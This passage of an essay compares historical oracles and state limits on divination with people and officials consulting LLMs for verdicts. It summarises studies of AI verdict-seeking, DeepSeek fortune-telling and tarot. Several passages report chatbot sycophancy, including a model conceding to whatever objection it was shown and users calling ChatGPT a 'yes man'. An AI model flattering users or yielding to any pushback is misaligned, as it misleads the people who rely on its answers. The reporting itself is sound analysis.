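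The quotation fitted the dispute so neatly that forgery or selective reading seems quite likely. Locking up the books had kept outsiders from quoting them, but it also meant nobody outside the board could check a quotation. The board's fifteen priests were senior politicians or their allies, and they served for life.

In 44 BCE there was a rumour that a priest in charge of the Sibylline books would announce that Julius Caesar, already king in fact, must also take the title. Cicero objects in *On Divination* that the Sibyl's verses name no person or date, so they could be made to fit anyone. He wants the books kept shut unless the Senate orders otherwise, and wants the priests to find anything in them except a king. *Assyrians, Chaldeans, Egyptians, Celts and others* (2023), an annotated selection from the dialogue, warns against assuming that Cicero agreed with everything his character says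 in it. But he was a committed republican, so he had good reason to agree on this point.

### The consul who watched the sky

Roman officials also needed Jupiter's permission for public business. Before an assembly or a battle, the magistrate in charge looked for signs, called auspices. A favourable result was valid only for that day, and permission to hold a vote did not indicate whether the proposed law was good. The augurs were the experts on the rules. They could break up an assembly by reporting an unfavourable sign, and could advise the Senate that someone had made a mistake in the ritual, but they could not propose a law or declare a war.

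A determined man could delay an assembly by a day, then do it again the next day. Lightning was a bad sign for an assembly. By the first century BCE, if a senior magistrate announced that he would be watching the sky, people assumed he would see lightning, and the assembly was not supposed to meet.

In 59 BCE the two consuls, Rome's highest magistrates, were Julius Caesar and his opponent Marcus Bibulus. Caesar proposed a law to give public land to army veterans and the poor. When Bibulus tried to stop the vote in the Forum, a crowd tipped a basket of dung over him and broke the rods that his attendants carried as a sign of his office. He stayed home for the rest of the year, about eight months, and kept sending word that he was watching the sky for omens. Caesar ignored him and passed law after law, and people joked that the two consuls that year were Julius and Caesar.

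Bibulus could make his announcements from home, without seeing any lightning. If they were valid, one man could stop all legislation for most of a year. Historians disagree about whether they were valid, because a magistrate normally had to report a sign to the assembly in person. Violence by Caesar's supporters had made it dangerous for Bibulus to appear, which weakens Caesar's side of the case.

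The tribune Publius Clodius raised the question again in 58 BCE. He had Bibulus confirm in public that he had been watching the sky whenever Caesar passed a law. When Clodius asked the augurs what followed from this, they answered that such laws were flawed. Cicero pointed out in *The Speech of M. T. Cicero Respecting the Answers of the Soothsayers* that this ruling would also undo the measure that had made Clodius eligible to be a tribune, because Caesar had pushed it through in the same year. The Senate never cancelled the laws, because by then too many people depended on them, including the veterans who had received land.

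Cicero's speech is mainly about a reply from the soothsayers, Etruscan experts whom the Senate consulted about prodigies. They had blamed several offences, including the treatment of sacred places as profane. Clodius said this meant Cicero's house, because he had consecrated part of the site while Cicero was in exile. Cicero argued that it meant places Clodius had violated. The Senate had consulted the official experts properly, but their reply didn't name a culprit, so the two enemies could each blame the other.

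### Burned prophecies and forbidden questions

Augustus, Rome's first emperor, suppressed private prophecy. The biographer Suetonius says that after Augustus became chief priest in 12 BCE, he collected and burned more than two thousand Greek and Latin prophecies that were anonymous or by little-known authors. He kept only a selection of the Sibylline books, which he stored in two gilded cases under the statue of Apollo in the temple he had built next to his house.

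In 11 CE, when he was in his seventies, Augustus also restricted what people could ask. According to the historian Cassius Dio, he banned diviners from making predictions for a client alone, and from making predictions about death even in front of witnesses. He then published the position of the stars at his own birth. Dio takes this as a sign that Augustus wasn't worried for himself. It also meant that anyone calculating his future had to start from a birth chart he had supplied.

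A prediction of an emperor's death was dangerous whether or not astrology worked, because it could help cause the death. Suppose a general would join a plot only if he thought the emperor would soon be gone. A prediction that the emperor will die this year gives him a reason to join, and that reason is stronger if he hears that other officers believe it. The rule about witnesses made it harder to spread such a prediction quietly.

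The bans don't seem to have worked well, because later emperors kept issuing new ones. Tacitus, who wrote about a century after Augustus, remarked that Rome would always forbid astrologers and always keep them. The emperors themselves helped undermine the bans. Tiberius, who succeeded Augustus, kept the astrologer Thrasyllus among his closest companions.

### The rule in the "Great Plan"

Unlike Roman law, a Chinese text called the "Great Plan" specified how much a sign should count against other reasons for acting. The text is a chapter of the *Book of Documents*, one of the Confucian classics. It is written as advice to the king who overthrew the Shang dynasty in the eleventh century BCE, though most modern scholars think it dates from centuries later.

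The chapter tells the king to appoint specialists in both turtle-shell and yarrow-stalk divination. Three men interpret each result, and the king follows any two who agree, so a courtier can't secure the result just by bribing one of them. When the king has doubts about an important matter, he should consult his own mind, then his ministers, then the common people, and finally the shell and the stalks. The text then gives the outcome for six combinations of answers.

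| Ruler | Ministers | People | Turtle shell | Yarrow stalks | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| For | For | For | For | For | "Great concord": good fortune for the ruler and his descendants |
| For | Against | Against | For | For | Good fortune |
| Against | For | Against | For | For | Good fortune |
| Against | Against | For | For | For | Good fortune |
| For | Against | Against | For | Against | Good fortune in affairs at home, misfortune abroad |
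| For | For | For | Against | Against | Good fortune in keeping still, misfortune in acting |

The five do not decide by majority vote. In the last row, three of the five are in favour, but the plan should not go ahead. In the row above, only two are in favour, but the ruler may still act at home.

The two oracles together have a veto, because the ruler, ministers and people can't safely act against them even if all three agree. The oracles can also overrule any two of these parties if the third sides with them. This lets either the ministers or the common people prevail over the ruler, which is remarkable in a text written for a king.

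Divination can block a plan or decide between people who disagree, but it probably can't start anything without human support. The last rule advises keeping still when the shell and stalks go against the people consulted. The table follows the usual reading, in which the humans want to act and the oracles are unfavourable. But the words would also fit the reverse case, where both oracles are favourable to a war that nobody wants, and on that reading the advice would again be to keep still.

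Five voices allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but the chapter lists only six. A voting rule that fits all six could fill the gaps. Suppose each oracle has two votes, each human party has one, and a plan needs five of the seven. Both oracles and one human party make five, so the plan passes. Three human parties without an oracle make only three, so it fails. The ruler and the shell also make only three, so their plan fails too, with a special exception for action at home. Under this rule, a plan backed by all three human parties and one oracle would pass with exactly five.

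But the six rows fit equally well with a rule that gives each oracle three votes and each human party one, and requires seven of the nine votes to pass a plan. Both oracles and one human party can still pass a plan with seven votes, but three human parties and one oracle now fall short with six. So we can't tell from the text whether a single oracle can block a plan that every human party supports.

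It also doesn't cover a ruler who gets a favourable answer from the stalks and an unfavourable one from the shell. The *Zuozhuan* describes such a case in the seventh century BCE. Duke Xian of Jin wanted to make Lady Li his principal wife. The shell was unfavourable and the stalks favourable, so he said he would follow the stalks. His diviner protested that the shell was more reliable. The duke married her anyway, and her scheming drove his heir to suicide and two other sons into exile. The story supports the higher rank that the "Great Plan" seems to give the shell. It also suggests why a ruler with two oracles needs a rule for disagreements before he hears the answers.

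If the shell and stalks were no better than coin tosses, both would oppose a plan one time in four, so a kingdom that unanimously supported good plans would have to give up a quarter of them. A foolish king whom everybody opposed would still get full approval one time in four and permission to act at home another one time in four, so the rule would restrain him only about half the time.

It protects even less against a dishonest king, because he appoints the diviners. If he can get the readings he wants from both sets, the second row of the table always applies, and his ministers and people can never stop him. If the ministers control the diviners, the third row always applies, and they can overrule him.

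### The Nechung oracle

The medium for the Tibetan government's state oracle is a monk of Nechung monastery, which was originally near Lhasa. Tibetans believe a protective spirit called Dorje Drakden enters him during a trance and speaks through him. The government has consulted Nechung since the seventeenth century, every New Year and at other times when it had a particular question.

In his autobiography, *Freedom in Exile* (1990), the present Dalai Lama, who led that government in Tibet and later in exile, writes that he consulted the oracle several times a year, although he knew that some Tibetans who thought of themselves as progressive disapproved. He did so because, looking back, he found that its answers had always turned out to be correct. But he also consulted his cabinet and his own conscience, and he compared the gods to an upper house of parliament and the cabinet to a lower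 one. He also insists that he outranks the spirit, describing himself as the commander and the spirit as his lieutenant, who bows to him.

He put this into practice in March 1959, when Chinese troops were close to his summer palace in Lhasa and a large crowd of Tibetans had surrounded it to protect him. The oracle at first advised him to stay and keep talking to the Chinese. He doubted this, so he performed *mo*, a simpler form of divination he could do himself, and got the same answer. On 17 March he consulted the oracle again. The medium shouted at him to leave that night, then wrote down the route to take. The Dalai Lama performed *mo* again before accepting, and the result matched the oracle's instruction. He escaped to India disguised as a soldier.

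The second check was weaker than it looks, because the Dalai Lama already knew the oracle's answer when he performed it. His claim about the oracle's record also relies on one believer's memory and judgment of its answers, a common problem with such claims. It is hard to judge whether the first advice, to stay, was correct. He later came to think that the spirit had known all along when he would have to leave, and had kept quiet so that the plan would not leak.

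A note in *Understanding Delphi through Tibet* mentions a later session that the journalist Pico Iyer watched, where monks stood around the medium and one wrote for ten minutes or more. The Dalai Lama was apparently not there. On such occasions he would depend on a written record, as a Greek city depended on its envoys.

The "Great Plan" has a rule for when its advisers disagree, but the Dalai Lama had none for weighing his oracle against his cabinet. He decided how much each should count, so he could easily set aside bad advice from the oracle, but nobody else could know when he had. A minister who lost an argument could not tell whether the decision came from the oracle, the rest of the cabinet or the Dalai Lama's own judgement. The arrangement limited the oracle's power but not the Dalai Lama's. He gave up his political powers to an elected leader in 2011.

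### What each kind of limit prevents

States limited oracles by controlling who could ask, what they could ask about, who read the answer and what else counted in the decision. Each limit would have stopped only some of the abuses in these stories.

| Limit | Example | What it makes harder | What it leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may ask | Only the Senate orders a reading of the Sibylline books | Private citizens using prophecy to stir up the public | The authorities asking when it suits them |
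| What they may ask | Auspices only permit or forbid an act that day; Augustus bans questions about death | An oracle setting policy, or encouraging a plot | Repeating a narrow power until it becomes a broad one |
| Who reads the answer | Three interpreters for each method in the "Great Plan" | Corruption of a single reader | Control of all the readers by whoever appoints them |
| What else counts | Ministers and people in the "Great Plan"; the Dalai Lama's cabinet | Acting on a bad answer that has no human support | The consultant choosing which advice to follow |

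Restricting who could ask would not have helped Demaratus, because the Spartan state sent the question to Delphi. Several independent readers might have helped him, but Delphi had only one Pythia on duty at a time. The Athenians' sealed jars made a bribe useless even with a single Pythia.

Most of these limits deal with dishonesty. They do little about an honest oracle that is wrong, since a mistaken verse is still mistaken when the proper board reads it on the Senate's orders. To guard against error, a state needs other advice that carries weight, and must be willing to act on it when the oracle disagrees. The "Great Plan" only partly allows this. The ministers and people can block a war that the oracles favor but no one wants, at least on the broader reading of its last rule, but they can't save a good plan once the shell and stalks have both opposed it.

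## How people and governments consult AI systems as oracles

People now ask large language models (LLMs) about many of the matters that visitors raised at Dodona, such as marriage, work and travel. LLMs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, are AI systems trained on very large bodies of text to answer questions in ordinary language. As with most oracles, the person asking cannot see how the answer was produced. But people also use LLMs for recipes, translations and computer code, and few would call that consulting an oracle. Anyone counting oracle-like consultations therefore has to decide first which questions qualify.

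### Four ways to hand over a judgement

Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, count a message as oracle use if it asks the system to supply a judgement, decision or text on a personal matter with no agreed right answer. They distinguish four oracle roles and pair each with an alternative that leaves the judgement to the user. The invented examples in the table concern a woman whose friend Anna has cancelled dinner.

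| Task | Oracle role | Example | Alternative role | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter | "Why did Anna really cancel?" | Contextualizer | "What are common reasons for cancelling late?" |
| Judging right and wrong | Evaluator | "Was that rude of her?" | Deliberator | "What would make it rude or excusable?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker | "Should I invite her again?" | Strategist | "What are my options now?" |
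| Writing | Ghost-writer | "Write her a reply." | Editor | "Make my reply sound warmer." |

People at Delphi usually asked whether it would be better to do a certain thing, which would count as a Decision-maker request. The Ghost-writer role fits the word "oracle" least well, because someone can ask for help with a letter without thinking the system knows anything they don't.

The scheme classifies the wording of a question, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't show what people do with the answer. Someone who types "Should I invite her again?" may disagree with the reply and do the opposite. Someone else may ask for options and take the first on the list. So the counts measure how often people ask for a verdict, which is related to deference but isn't the same thing.

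### Whether people ask for more verdicts than before

Cheng and colleagues used an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, to sort messages into the eight roles or none, and checked its labels against those of two human experts on 219 messages. The model agreed with an expert a little over 70 per cent of the time, compared with 11 per cent for random guessing, and the experts agreed with each other about as well as with the model. That is respectable for such a subjective task, but it means many individual labels are debatable.

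They first studied about 68,000 public messages. About 60,000 came from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT conversations from February 2023 to May 2024, and had passed a filter that removed most messages with nothing personal in them. The rest came from ThoughtTrace, a smaller collection from 2026. Only 18 per cent of the WildChat messages and 38 per cent of the ThoughtTrace messages fitted any of the eight roles. When people asked about someone's motives or about right and wrong, more than 90 per cent wanted a verdict, compared with slightly under half when they were choosing what to do. In ThoughtTrace, men, people under 34 and those who used AI at least weekly asked for verdicts more often than others.

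To look for trends, the researchers calculated the correlation, *r*, between time and each role's share of the personal questions. An *r* of 1 would mean that the share rose in a straight line, and −1 that it fell in one, but *r* doesn't measure the size of the change. In WildChat, the Interpreter and Evaluator shares both rose (*r* = 0.55) and the Strategist share fell (*r* = −0.72).

These trends depend on which total the shares are measured against. Suppose a student sends 100 messages in a month, and 20 of them are personal questions, ten asking for a verdict and ten for help in reaching his own. A year later he again sends 100 messages in a month, with ten of the first kind but only five of the second. Requests for verdicts have risen from 50 to 67 per cent of his personal questions, although he makes no more of them than before. When Cheng and colleagues measured the WildChat roles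 as shares of all messages, only the rise in Interpreter requests remained statistically significant.

People may behave differently when they know that strangers will read their conversations, so the researchers also built a tool that labelled each message in volunteers' own chat histories, and the volunteers shared only the labels. Of 932 people who started the survey on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants, 139 qualified and 52 finished. All lived in the United States and already used ChatGPT or Claude for personal matters. They contributed labels for 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026.

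The oracle share of their personal questions rose steadily (*r* = 0.80), with clear increases for Decision-maker and Interpreter. As a share of all their messages, oracle use rose from 7.3 per cent in the first three months to 13.0 per cent in the last three. That trend was weaker (*r* = 0.42), and a trend at least as strong would occur by chance about one time in nine. The starting figure is also very unreliable, because only three people sent messages in the first period. They sent 82 between them, so 7.3 per cent amounts to six messages. The last period has 23,714 messages from all 52 people.

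These people certainly asked AI for more verdicts over time, because they used it much more. It is less certain that verdicts make up a growing share of their requests. The best evidence for that comes from messages about work and study, where the odds that a message asked for a decision rose by 35 per cent a year over the last two years. Messages about relationships had no such increase. With only 52 people, a few heavy users could account for much of this.

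The volunteers didn't know their own habits well. Before seeing their data, they ranked the roles by how often they used them, and only 12 of 52 correctly named the most common one. Random guessing among the eight roles would have produced about six or seven correct answers. As a group, they ranked Decision-maker fourth, when it was first, and Deliberator second, when it was second to last.

Part of this gap may come from the survey, which described the Deliberator role as getting "more information to make a judgment". That sounds as if it includes looking up facts, but the AI judge excluded factual questions. The survey also asked about the past six months, while the histories could go back years. Neither difference explains why people underestimated how often they asked for decisions.

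After seeing charts of their use, 35 of the 52 expressed surprise, and 19 said they meant to rely less on AI in this way. One wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?" The charts may have encouraged this reaction by labelling the two kinds of use "Tell me what to think or do" and "Help me work it out myself", since few people would want the first label to describe them. Even so, 25 thought they used AI about the right amount, and 23 thought they used it too much. Nobody followed up to see whether their use changed.

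### What leads people to ask for verdicts

People might ask an AI for a verdict because of what they believe about AI, or because of how it replies. Cheng and colleagues tested the first explanation in a preregistered experiment with 520 people. Each person chose a dilemma from their own life, such as whether to ask for a raise, and discussed it in a written chat with an LLM. The researchers told 266 of them that they were talking to an AI and 254 that they were talking to another participant. For the second group, the LLM had instructions to play a person, and its replies arrived after realistic delays.

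People who knew they were talking to an AI asked for verdicts in 20.0 per cent of their messages, compared with 11.1 per cent for people who thought they were talking to a human. About 65 per cent of the first group and 51 per cent of the second asked for at least one verdict. Within the AI group, people who had described AI more warmly beforehand were more likely to ask for verdicts.

But people asked for verdicts in 29.7 per cent of opening messages to the AI and 26.4 per cent of those to the supposed human, a difference that chance could easily produce. The partner's replies could have influenced every message except the first. If everybody sent seven messages, people must have asked for verdicts in about 18 per cent of later messages to the AI and 9 per cent of those to the supposed human. An ordinary chatbot and a chatbot imitating a stranger write differently, and that may explain more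 of the result than what people believed about their partner.

People's leanings on the dilemma also shifted by about the same amount in both groups, so neither group deferred more to the AI in the end. Those who asked for a verdict shifted more than those who didn't, but perhaps they asked because they were less decided to begin with.

For the second explanation, Cheng and colleagues reanalysed conversations from an earlier study of sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to agree with or flatter its user. For three weeks, 1,015 people talked regularly to a randomly assigned chatbot that either took their side, challenged them or was balanced. Verdicts made up 5.4 per cent of messages to the sycophantic chatbot, 5.5 per cent to the challenging one and 4.4 per cent to the balanced one.

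A chatbot that argued with people had as large an effect as one that flattered them, so flattery isn't the main factor. Both chatbots took positions. Users of the flattering chatbot increasingly asked for interpretations of themselves and others, while users of the argumentative one increasingly asked who was right. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so this is better evidence of cause than the trends in people's histories, but the effect was one extra request per hundred messages.

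Cheng and colleagues got all seven chatbots they tested to give fewer verdicts by telling them that the user wanted to work the matter out alone. Further training had the same effect on the four models they could retrain. The researchers then asked 198 people to compare the retrained models' replies with the originals. Those asked only which reply they preferred chose the retrained model's 46 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for those asked to imagine that they wanted to reason for themselves. Both figures are close to even, but training models on what users like at first sight would push them slightly towards giving verdicts.

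### Fortune-telling with DeepSeek

Some people also use an LLM as an oracle in the older sense, by asking it to tell their fortune. In *Divination by Prompt* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues studied this on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media platform used mostly by young women. They searched for DeepSeek, a free Chinese LLM, together with *xuanxue*, and collected 232 posts and 23,340 comments from before mid-April 2025. *Xuanxue* once meant a school of philosophy and now covers anything mystical. Users prefer it to "fortune-telling", which can trigger the platform's censorship. The researchers also interviewed 26 users and six professional diviners.

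The largest group of comments, about 6,300, concerned general fortune readings. Many of these used *bazi*, a Chinese system for working out a person's fate from the year, month, day and hour of birth. Around 3,400 were about love and marriage, and 3,200 were about jobs and exams. Another 1,500 were about the luckiest minute to draw in computer games where players pay for a random prize. People also asked about lost earphones, concert tickets and dead pets.

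Convenience attracted many of the interviewees. One student said she would never ask a human fortune-teller which celebrity to follow, but could ask an AI anything. Another pointed out that a human diviner expects money or a favour in return. Some had tried AI fortune-telling only because it was popular and free, while others turned to it when they were anxious. One woman preparing for an exam said she didn't believe in it but that it calmed her.

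Users put a lot of work into their prompts, the instructions they type. A typical prompt tells DeepSeek that it is a top *bazi* master, gives the birth details and orders it to follow the traditional method strictly. Some prompts add tarot, astrology and the I Ching. In most categories, between 10 and 25 per cent of comments asked for prompts, offered them or discussed how to improve them. An Ifá diviner spends years memorising verses, but anyone can copy a prompt in seconds, so some of the authority moves from the specialist to a crowd of users who compare results and correct each other's wording.

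Forty-three per cent of the posts and comments expressed belief in the readings, 18 per cent expressed disbelief, and the rest were neutral or unclear. Li and colleagues warn that people with no interest in fortune-telling would rarely join these discussions. Successful predictions also make better posts than failed ones, just as they made better stories about older oracles. The figures therefore describe enthusiasts and don't measure Chinese opinion in general.

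People mostly explained their belief by saying that a reading fitted their lives. One person was amazed that DeepSeek's answer mentioned a change of school in the fourth grade. Li and colleagues attribute such reactions largely to the Barnum effect, people's readiness to accept a description as uniquely theirs when it would fit almost anyone, and to a tendency to remember the statements that were right.

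Another interviewee was impressed by the answers her boyfriend got from DeepSeek about his driving. After a drive, he would draw tarot cards, enter them into DeepSeek and ask whether he had committed a traffic offence. Sometimes the answer was that he was fine, and sometimes that the police might have spotted him but were too lazy to write a ticket. She remembered the answers as almost always right, but either one counts as correct if no ticket arrives, and only a definite prediction of a ticket could easily fail.

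Some users tested DeepSeek by asking the same question in separate chats. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so the answers often differed, and many people concluded that the readings were worthless. An I Ching user can attribute such differences to the moment of the cast, but a *bazi* user can't, because a birth date doesn't change. Several users who knew *bazi* found that DeepSeek had drawn up the birth chart incorrectly. They blamed the software and kept their faith in *bazi*, much as Azande blamed bad poison.

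Other users compared DeepSeek with Gemini, ChatGPT and the Chinese model Doubao, and took agreement as a sign of accuracy. Agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models were trained on overlapping text and can repeat the same popular interpretation. Assyrian liver-readers in separate rooms could likewise have learned the same mistake from the same tablets.

One user pasted DeepSeek's reading into Gemini, whose reply rejected it. The user then pasted that reply into DeepSeek, whose next response conceded. The user concluded that Gemini knew more, but a system inclined to agree with whatever it is shown would have conceded to a bad objection too. Li and colleagues also cite research by Ling on people who keep adding details and asking DeepSeek for another reading until they like the answer. Repeating a reading is much easier with a free chatbot than it was for a Yi client,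 who had to burn another shoulder blade.

The professional diviners agreed that the models get charts wrong, but some also argued that following the procedure correctly isn't enough. One said that even a perfect model could replace only beginners, because a master needs spiritual ability, and another said that a human reading depends on a connection of energy. Diviners have an obvious interest in saying so, and some people who attacked DeepSeek in the comments went on to recommend a human master. But at least one ordinary user with nothing to sell made the same argument.

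### Tarot readers who use AI

DeepSeek's users often have it do the whole reading, while experienced tarot readers are more selective about what they delegate to AI. Prock, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretive Cultures*, interviewed twelve people in the United States, Canada and Mexico who use AI to help them read tarot for themselves. A tarot reader draws some cards at random from a deck of 78 picture cards, each with traditional meanings, and relates them to a question.

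The same tarot cards can be interpreted in different ways. *We talked to 12 tarot card readers who are using AI* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and Goblot, 2026), a short account of the same interviews, gives the hypothetical example of a person who asks about changing career and draws the Fool, which signifies a leap into the unknown, and the Ten of Wands, which signifies a crushing load. The cards could mean that she should leave her job because she is exhausted, or that the next job will be just as tiring.

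Three of the twelve let the AI do all the interpreting before they looked at the cards themselves. One compared working out how several cards fit together to doing sudoku in her head, and was glad to be spared the effort. Others made their own reading first, then used the AI to look for what they had missed. One woman asks ChatGPT for three interpretations and considers whether one she would never have thought of fits better. In Cheng and colleagues' terms, the AI is an Interpreter in the first approach and a Contextualizer in the second.

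Several readers valued the AI as an outsider with no stake in the matter. In Boyer's theory, pebbles and palm nuts were persuasive for the same reason. But the AI's replies depend on what the user has typed, so they are less detached than a drawn card. One reader said ChatGPT could be "a little bit of a yes man", and another thought AI was designed to tell users what they want to hear, though both went on using it. Some also worried that relying on it would weaken their intuition, but newer readers were less concerned about this than experienced ones.

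Some readers also let the AI draw the cards. An LLM asked to name a card produces a likely word, so unlike a shuffled deck it may well favour famous cards such as the Fool. One reader got round this by having a random number generator choose the card. Another found meaning in things the AI made up during a reading, just as in a card that falls out of the deck.

The twelve interviewees aren't typical of tarot readers. When the researchers asked moderators of online groups to let them advertise the study, about three-quarters never replied. Of those who replied, 70 per cent refused, often because the study involved AI. People who had given up on AI readings, or disliked them from the start, were unlikely to be interviewed. The study is good evidence of the ways people combine tarot and AI, but twelve interviews can't establish how common each of them is.

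### Belief in AI and belief in astrology

*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (2024) describes a study of whether people who believe AI predictions also tend to believe astrology. The 238 participants rated fictitious predictions about their own behaviour. Some supposedly came from an AI, some from astrology and some from a personality test.

People who found the astrological predictions more believable also found the AI ones more believable. In a regression that held other factors constant, each extra point a person gave astrology went with 0.31 of a point more for AI, and each extra point for the personality test went with 0.46 of a point more. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024), which gives identical figures and so appears to use the same data, lists these factors, which include age, education, gullibility, belief in the paranormal and trust in AI.

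The researchers conclude that people are less rational about AI predictions than is commonly assumed. The result is evidence against the idea that trusting AI and trusting astrology are opposite attitudes. But the link with the personality test was stronger than the link with astrology, which suggests a simpler explanation, that some people may give higher ratings to any statement about themselves, whatever its source. A better test would mix accurate AI predictions with made-up ones to see whether believers in astrology are worse at telling them apart.

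### Chatbots in public office

When an official consults a chatbot, the result can affect other people. In August 2025 the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, told the business newspaper *Dagens industri* that he quite often used ChatGPT and a French service, Le Chat, for a second opinion. He asked them what others had done, or whether the government should think the complete opposite. Critics worried about security and the influence of the companies behind the systems. Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, objected, "We didn't vote for ChatGPT." Kristersson's spokesman replied that the prime minister didn't give the chatbots sensitive information and used them only for rough guidance.

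The questions Kristersson described are closer to a Strategist's work than a Decision-maker's, but outsiders have only his description of them. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request to obtain the actual ChatGPT records of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, and published them in March 2025. He had asked why small businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on, and what "antimatter" and "digital inclusion" meant. His department said that his use of ChatGPT didn't replace advice from officials. He wanted a recommendation about podcasts, but most of his other questions were ones a person might look up in an encyclopedia.

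Other officials have put a chatbot's words into law or into a judgment. In 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, had ChatGPT draft a rule to stop the city charging residents for replacing stolen water meters. He submitted the text unchanged without telling his colleagues that ChatGPT had written it, and they passed it unanimously. He disclosed this only after the rule became law, saying the council would never have voted on it if he had done so earlier. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent. Rosário hid ChatGPT's role because he expected it to reduce the proposal's authority, whereas Greek cities publicised an oracle's part in a decision because it added authority.

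In the same year a Colombian judge, Juan Manuel Padilla, quoted ChatGPT in a ruling that an insurer must cover an autistic child's treatment. He had asked it, among other things, whether autistic children were exempt from therapy fees. Colombia's Constitutional Court reviewed the case in 2024 and let the result stand because he had reached his decision on legal grounds before consulting the chatbot. It also held that AI can't replace a judge's own reasoning, and called for guidelines for the courts. The chatbot had ratified a decision the judge had already made, which is how historians describe the role of many Greek oracles.

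A few governments have given AI systems official titles. In June 2025 the United Arab Emirates announced that a national AI system would become a non-voting advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100 per cent" free of corruption. Diella, which appears on screen as a woman in traditional dress, had started in January 2025 as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people get official documents.

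Albanians have long suspected ministers of awarding contracts to friends, and Rama essentially argued that software would be detached because it has no friends to favor. The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. Legally, the decree gave Rama responsibility for creating and running Diella, but didn't make it a minister in the ordinary sense. The government didn't explain at the time what human oversight there would be or how a losing bidder could challenge a decision.

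The people who build an AI system, write its instructions and choose its data may have friends to favor, even though the software has none. The Athenians made bribery useless by ensuring that neither the envoys nor the Pythia knew what was in the jars. Albania announced no comparable safeguard for Diella. In December 2025 prosecutors put the director and deputy director of the state agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. The accusations were unproven and concerned the officials' own conduct, not any decision by Diella.

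## When deference to an opaque AI is justified

Rama's case for Diella was much like the villagers' reason for trusting pebbles over a neighbour. *On Algorithmic Divination*, a CASTAC essay by Carlson, Wilenius and Corliss, takes the resemblance further and opens with the sentence "Algorithms are tools of divination." The comparison holds up much better in some respects than in others. If it held in every respect, trusting an AI's answer would be no wiser than trusting a poisoned fowl.

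### What algorithms share with divination

Divination and AI are similar in that the people who rely on them can't see how an answer was reached. Lazaro (2023), in *Algorithmic Divination*, gives three reasons for this in the case of algorithms: most people lack the training, companies keep their methods secret, and a system that learns from data builds its own categories, which may make no sense even to specialists. The first two reasons also applied in Rome, where people who hired a liver-reader didn't know the technique and the state locked up the Sibylline books. But somebody could always read the liver or the books, while nobody can read a large AI system in that way. A Japanese researcher who had trained one on chest x-rays told Carlson that it had over a hundred million parameters (adjustable numbers), "so we cannot see what they are thinking inside".

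Algorithms also look impartial, which helps people avoid responsibility. *Enchanted Determinism* (Campolo and Crawford, 2020) examines how people talk about deep learning, the technique behind LLMs and most other recent AI. Experts call it magical because they can't fully explain why it works, but they also praise its precision. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, for example, described it as "still a kind of magic". Campolo and Crawford think this combination protects the builders, who can take credit for the accuracy and claim they couldn't have foreseen the harm. *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025) also criticizes companies for using claims of magic to avoid legal or moral responsibility.

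People excuse the failures of predictive software much as the Azande excused those of their oracles. In *Reducing the contingency of the world*, Larsson and Viktorelius (2022) followed a project to save fuel on cargo ships. Its software learned from past voyages and weather records how a ship would behave in given conditions, and one developer called it "automagic" and a "crystal ball". When a prediction disappointed users, the team sometimes blamed the model, but it also blamed people for using the tool incorrectly. The team also worried that outsiders might feed the system false signals, which Larsson and Viktorelius compare to a sorcerer's counter-magic.

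But the shipping company could compare each prediction with what the ship did. Larsson and Viktorelius acknowledge that people can systematically evaluate such predictions and make them more reliable, which they can't do with magic. They mention this briefly, but this difference matters more than all the similarities when someone is deciding whether to trust the software.

In the CASTAC essay, Carlson and her colleagues write that divination is "rarely concerned with truth", and that the accuracy of AI predictions about Covid mattered much less than the pursuit of consensus and hope. In the next sentence they cite Hong and Henrich on how people explain away failed predictions. They then quote Boyer as if he were reporting a finding, when he was complaining that scholars overlook the search for accurate information.

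Hong and Henrich wrote the cited article to argue the opposite. They make the same argument about one Yi group in *Instrumentality, Empiricism, and Rationality in Nuosu Divination*, and they have evidence that the difference matters to patients. A doctor in south-west China told them that local health education mainly aimed to get people to go to hospital first. Some people who started with traditional healing arrived only after their appendicitis had become acute. Likewise, hospital staff with one free bed need to know which Covid patient is going to get worse, and a shared sense of hope won't help them predict that.

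### A record in place of an explanation

Cicero's brother Quintus argued that we should judge divination by its results. Lazaro shows that a 2013 book on predictive analytics, which contains the phrase "prediction trumps explanation", makes nearly the same argument. Cicero replied to Quintus that a philosopher must look for causes, and asked what could possibly connect a cleft in a liver with a sum of money.

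Deferring to an opaque AI can be justified even if no one can explain its reasoning, despite Cicero's objections to unexplained methods. Doctors prescribed aspirin for more than seventy years before anyone could explain how it worked, and they were right to. Quintus, who defended divination, had no count of how often its predictions came true and how often they failed.

The philosopher Juan Durán and the ethicist Karin Jongsma defend a modern version of his position in *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), an article about medical AI. Their view is a form of reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true beliefs. You need good evidence that the process is reliable, but you don't need to follow it yourself. Durán has suggested that this evidence can come from tests of the program against known results, checks that small changes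 don't disrupt it, its history of successes and failures, and the judgement of people who know the subject.

Suppose a hospital tries out a program on photographs of 1,000 moles. Biopsies have already shown that 100 are cancerous and 900 harmless.

| Who or what decides | Cancers found (of 100) | Harmless moles cleared (of 900) | Correct in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program | 90 | 840 | 930 |
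| The hospital's doctors | 80 | 800 | 880 |
| A rule that calls every mole harmless | 0 | 900 | 900 |
| A fair coin | 50 | 450 | 500 |

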